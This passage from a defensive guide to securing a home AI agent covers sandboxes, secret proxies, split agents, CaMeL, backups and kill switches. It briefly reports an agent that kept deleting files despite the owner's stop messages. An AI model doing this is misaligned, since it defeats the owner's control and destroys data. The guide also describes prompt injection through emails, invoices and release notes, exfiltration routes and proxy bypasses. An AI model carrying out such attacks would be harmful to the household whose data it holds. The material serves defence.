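For maintenance, the owner can review a whole change at once instead of approving each command. Programmers do this with a pull request, a proposal that shows which lines of a set of files would change and waits for someone to merge it. Rsgm manages about a dozen groups of containers this way:

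1. Rsgm plans an update with the agent, which works on a separate virtual machine.
2. The agent edits a copy of the configuration files and uploads it as a separate branch.
3. Rsgm opens a pull request, reads the changed lines and merges them.
4. Other software notices the merge and updates the services.

The agent has its own account on the file server, and that account cannot write to the branch the services update from. The virtual machine can reach the internet and the file server but not the services. Rsgm is therefore comfortable giving the agent full rights on the virtual machine. If someone used text planted in release notes to take over the agent, it could damage that machine and propose a harmful change, but it could not install the change.

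A tired owner could still merge a harmful line hidden in a long proposal. Because the virtual machine has internet access, a hijacked agent could also send out any secrets stored among the configuration files. CodeReport Global points out that a clean set of changes doesn't prove the agent did nothing else while preparing them.

Rsgm loses little convenience on maintenance. Changing the network settings of every container used to take hours of tracing connections, and Rsgm can now start the job and approve the result from a phone. The main annoyance is that the agent can't read the logs of automatic tests on the file server, so it can't diagnose a failed test without help. But the workflow covers only settings kept in files. It can't find an invoice or turn the heating down, so a family that wants to do those things by chat needs another agent or another set of tools.

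### Sandboxes and network limits

In a properly configured sandbox, a command that looks for password files can search only the folder the owner has provided. Holloran considers limits on file and network access the real boundary, as long as the owner also keeps secrets out of the sandbox.

OpenClaw 2.0 added an option to restrict the agent's file access to its workspace, but TechSpot reports that sandboxing is still off by default. Pogorelec reports that the 2.0 installer now stops before making any changes if the set-up would expose OpenClaw to a network without authentication.

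A sandbox often restricts only some of an agent's tools. In Claude Code, the sandbox applies to shell commands but not to file tools or MCP servers, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. In the example household, a sandbox with the same limits would prevent a shell command from reading the photo library's database, but the email tool could still send a message to anyone unless the owner restricted it separately.

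Network limits can stop data from leaving by routes the owner never intended to open, such as a web address with data hidden in it. OpenClaw can send its web traffic through a filtering program called a proxy, but OpenClaw's *Network proxy* states that the owner has to supply and run it. A program that ignores the proxy settings can bypass the filter. A firewall on the router, or a container network without internet access, is harder to bypass because the agent doesn't control it.

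With a strict list of allowed sites, the agent can't open a new recipe page or compare prices until the owner adds the site. The owner may also have to grant the sandbox access to folders one by one, which is the kind of setup people hoped an agent would do for them.

OpenClaw 2.0 also has an incognito mode, which keeps the conversation out of the saved records but does not provide isolation. Pogorelec notes that the model provider still receives every message and that tools can still write files.

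### Credentials outside the model's view

OpenClaw now has a secret store with two kinds of entry, protected and agent-readable. The agent can never read back a protected secret, but it can print or send an agent-readable value, so the owner has to choose the right kind. When the agent needs a new key, it can open a masked prompt, and the value the owner types goes into the store without passing through the chat.

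OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes how a command can use a protected secret without containing it. The command receives a meaningless placeholder, and a local proxy replaces it with the real key only if the owner has linked that key to the exact host receiving the request. If a planted instruction makes the agent send the placeholder to a stranger's website, the proxy blocks the request. Someone who obtained the placeholder some other way couldn't use it as a key.

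The proxy is off by default, and three of its limits matter in a home:

- It never adds a secret to an unencrypted HTTP request, and it supports encrypted requests only on the standard port. Home Assistant's own example of a local address uses plain HTTP on port 8123, so the owner would first have to set up encrypted addresses for such services.
- Sandboxed commands can't use it. For commands that need a key, the owner has to choose between OpenClaw's sandbox and its proxy.
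- A running command keeps the secrets it started with. After changing a key, the owner also has to stop old background commands.

Hermes Agent combines the two protections differently, and its setup is also optional. According to Nous Research's *Egress proxy*, the sandbox holds only placeholders for the keys, and a proxy on the host machine adds the real ones.

As OpenClaw's *Secrets* acknowledges, hiding a key doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted service, so all 240 routes in the example household would remain. The store is a database file with restricted permissions, and hiding values from the model doesn't stop an agent with a shell on the host from reading files.

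OpenClaw's *1Password secrets broker* describes an optional tool that lets the agent read selected 1Password fields. A rule for each field allows access, refuses it or asks the owner, and a log records every attempt. This suits an agent that has to fill in a password on a web page, but any field the agent reads enters its context.

OpenAI runs its internal persistent agents with sandboxing, automatic review, separate agent identities and monitoring. A home server owner could copy the general idea, but each layer is another piece of software to configure and update.

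### Several agents with fewer services each

Dividing the services among several agents limits what any one agent can combine. Suppose the household replaces its central agent with four agents and gives none of them access to the password manager. The numbers in the table are counts of services.

| Agent | Services | Takes in outsiders' text | Holds private data | Can send data out | Routes for theft |
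|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | email, shared calendar | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Records | document archive, photo library, file store, notes, household accounts, location history | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| House | home automation, camera recorder, backups, uptime monitor, notification service | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leisure | feed reader, saved web pages, recipe book, media server, audiobook server, family website | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

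The total falls from 240 routes to 8, all within email and the calendar. The number of ways outsiders' text can change or delete something falls from 100 to 22, of which four go through the messages agent, six through the records agent and 12 through the leisure agent. No outsider's text reaches the agent that controls the door and the backups. Different agents control the photos and their backups, so one misunderstanding about disk space can't destroy both.

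A planted email can still expose the mailbox and the calendar, and a scanned letter could still lead the records agent to delete photos. The split also works only if the agents are really separate. OpenClaw's *Security* warns that agents with the message tool can by default send messages to other conversations and other chat services. This would give the records agent a way out, adding 1 × 6 × 1 = 6 routes, and the messages agent a third way out, adding 4 more, for a total of 18. The owner needs to restrict both that tool and the default that lets agents read each other's conversations.

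OpenClaw recommends separate gateways for people who don't trust each other. They would also keep a family's accounts apart from its news feed more firmly than several agents on one gateway would. But an owner with four gateways has to update each one, and someone who struggled to keep one up to date may leave all four out of date.

The largest cost is the loss of tasks that cross the new boundaries:

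| Request | Agents needed | What the owner now does |
|---|---|---|
| Find the boiler invoice, enter the service date and turn the heating down | records, messages, house | asks three agents and copies the date |
| Send last year's tax papers to the accountant | records, messages | attaches the files by hand |
| Add a recipe's cooking time to the calendar | leisure, messages | copies the time |
| Find a receipt in the email and forward it | messages | nothing extra |
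| Turn the lights off and check that the backup ran | house | nothing extra |

The first two are the kind of request that justified a central agent. The owner could build a coordinator that passes text between the four agents, but an instruction planted in an invoice could then reach another agent along with the date. A safer coordinator would pass only values in a fixed format, such as dates, and reject everything else.

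### Fixing the plan before reading outsiders' text

Some designs still allow requests that involve several services, but decide the steps before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. The best-known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). One model receives only the owner's request and writes a short program from it. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from documents when the program calls it. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before every tool call.

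For the boiler request, the program would search the archive, use the second model to extract the service date, create a calendar entry and lower the heating. A request for the household accounts in the invoice could not add a step, because the model that writes the steps never reads the invoice. The rules can also block a tax document from being sent to an address that came from an incoming email. This resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, because permission is attached to each piece of data instead of coming from the agent's general authority.

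With CaMeL, an agent completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of office-style tasks that tests agents against planted instructions, compared with 84% for an undefended system. If a family made 20 equally hard requests a day, CaMeL would add one or two failures a day. The experiments used 2025 models, so the gap is more informative than either percentage, though newer models may have changed it too.

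CaMeL can't verify whether a value is true, so a false service date in the invoice would go into the calendar. The design also handles poorly any request whose steps depend on the text, such as "do whatever the school's email asks". The owner would have to read that email and say what to do.

A pre-built workflow, in a program such as n8n, fixes the steps even earlier. The owner could build one that runs whenever a new invoice arrives, uses a model to extract the due date, checks that the result is a date and adds it to the calendar. The owner could then give the chat agent a single tool that starts this workflow, and no direct access to the archive or the calendar.

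Workflows suit repeated jobs, but the owner has to anticipate each one. Twenty services make 190 possible pairs, and an owner is unlikely to build a workflow for every useful combination.

### Recovering from what gets through

A backup that the agent cannot delete, even with a shell on the server, limits the damage from both attacks and mistakes. One way to set this up is to have a second machine log in to the server and collect the files, so that the server holds no credential for the second machine. Another is to use storage that lets the server add new copies but not delete old ones.

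The sample script in digitalknk's guide saves the backup in the same user's home folder. That helps after a bad setting or a failed update, but an agent with a shell under that user could delete both the original and the copy. OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) added full backups, but the owner still has to decide where to keep them. The owner should also protect them as carefully as the server, because the agent's saved state can include credentials and private conversations.

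HomeButler's "drill" command tests a backup by starting the application from the latest copy on an isolated network, checking that it answers a web request, and then removing the test setup. In the project's example with Uptime Kuma, this takes two seconds. The drill supports ten applications, including Vaultwarden and Jellyfin but not Immich, Nextcloud or Paperless-ngx, so the owner would have to test the family's photos and documents another way. Passing the drill also doesn't prove that the backup is complete, because an application may answer a web request even with half its files missing.

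Backups can't retrieve a stolen document or unsend an email, so for those cases the owner needs logs that the agent can't edit. Copying each service's log to another machine preserves it if someone takes over the server. The copies also record what the family does, so the owner should delete them after a while. For the agent's own session logs, digitalknk suggests keeping them for 7 to 30 days.

The owner also needs a fast way to stop everything. Lee wants several, including stopping the gateway, disabling a tool profile and revoking a token. Stopping the gateway halts a confused agent within seconds, but a thief who has copied a token can still use it. Revoking the token stops both the agent and the thief, but replacing about 25 secrets at three minutes each would take 75 minutes.

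The example household could therefore start by disconnecting the agent's machine or container from the network, which cuts the agent off from all 20 services at once. Next, the owner would revoke the credentials that work from anywhere on the internet, such as those for hosted email, the Telegram bot and the model provider. Replacing the tokens for services at home is less urgent because those services are behind the VPN. If someone may have paired an unknown device with the gateway, digitalknk's procedure is to stop the gateway, remove every paired device, replace the gateway's token and re-pair only familiar devices.

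The switch must not depend on the agent. Yue's messages from a phone did not stop the deletions, and a "stop everything" command in the chat could fail the same way. A separate page opened through the VPN would work while the agent is busy, but the owner would have to set it up and test it occasionally.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Failures it stops | Failures it leaves | What the user gives up |
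|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts, read-only tokens, named tools | actions outside the agent's rights | misuse of the rights it keeps | some actions by chat, several hours of set-up |
| Approval of serious actions | harmful actions that a person recognises | requests that someone approves without reading | a few interruptions a day, unattended jobs that need approval |
| Pull requests | unreviewed configuration changes | harmful lines that the owner misses | immediate changes; everyday requests need another tool |
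| Sandbox and network limits | access to other files and unapproved sites | misuse of tools outside the sandbox | free browsing and easy access to files |
| Credentials outside the model's view | leaked keys in chats and commands | misuse of permitted services | simple set-up, some local and sandboxed commands |
| Several separate agents | combinations of services across agents | attacks within one agent's group | requests that cross groups, one program to update |
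| Plans fixed in advance | new steps added by outsiders' text | false information in that text | open-ended requests, some successful tasks |
| Protected backups, independent logs, quick revocation | permanent loss and prolonged access | data already stolen or sent | storage space and time for regular tests |
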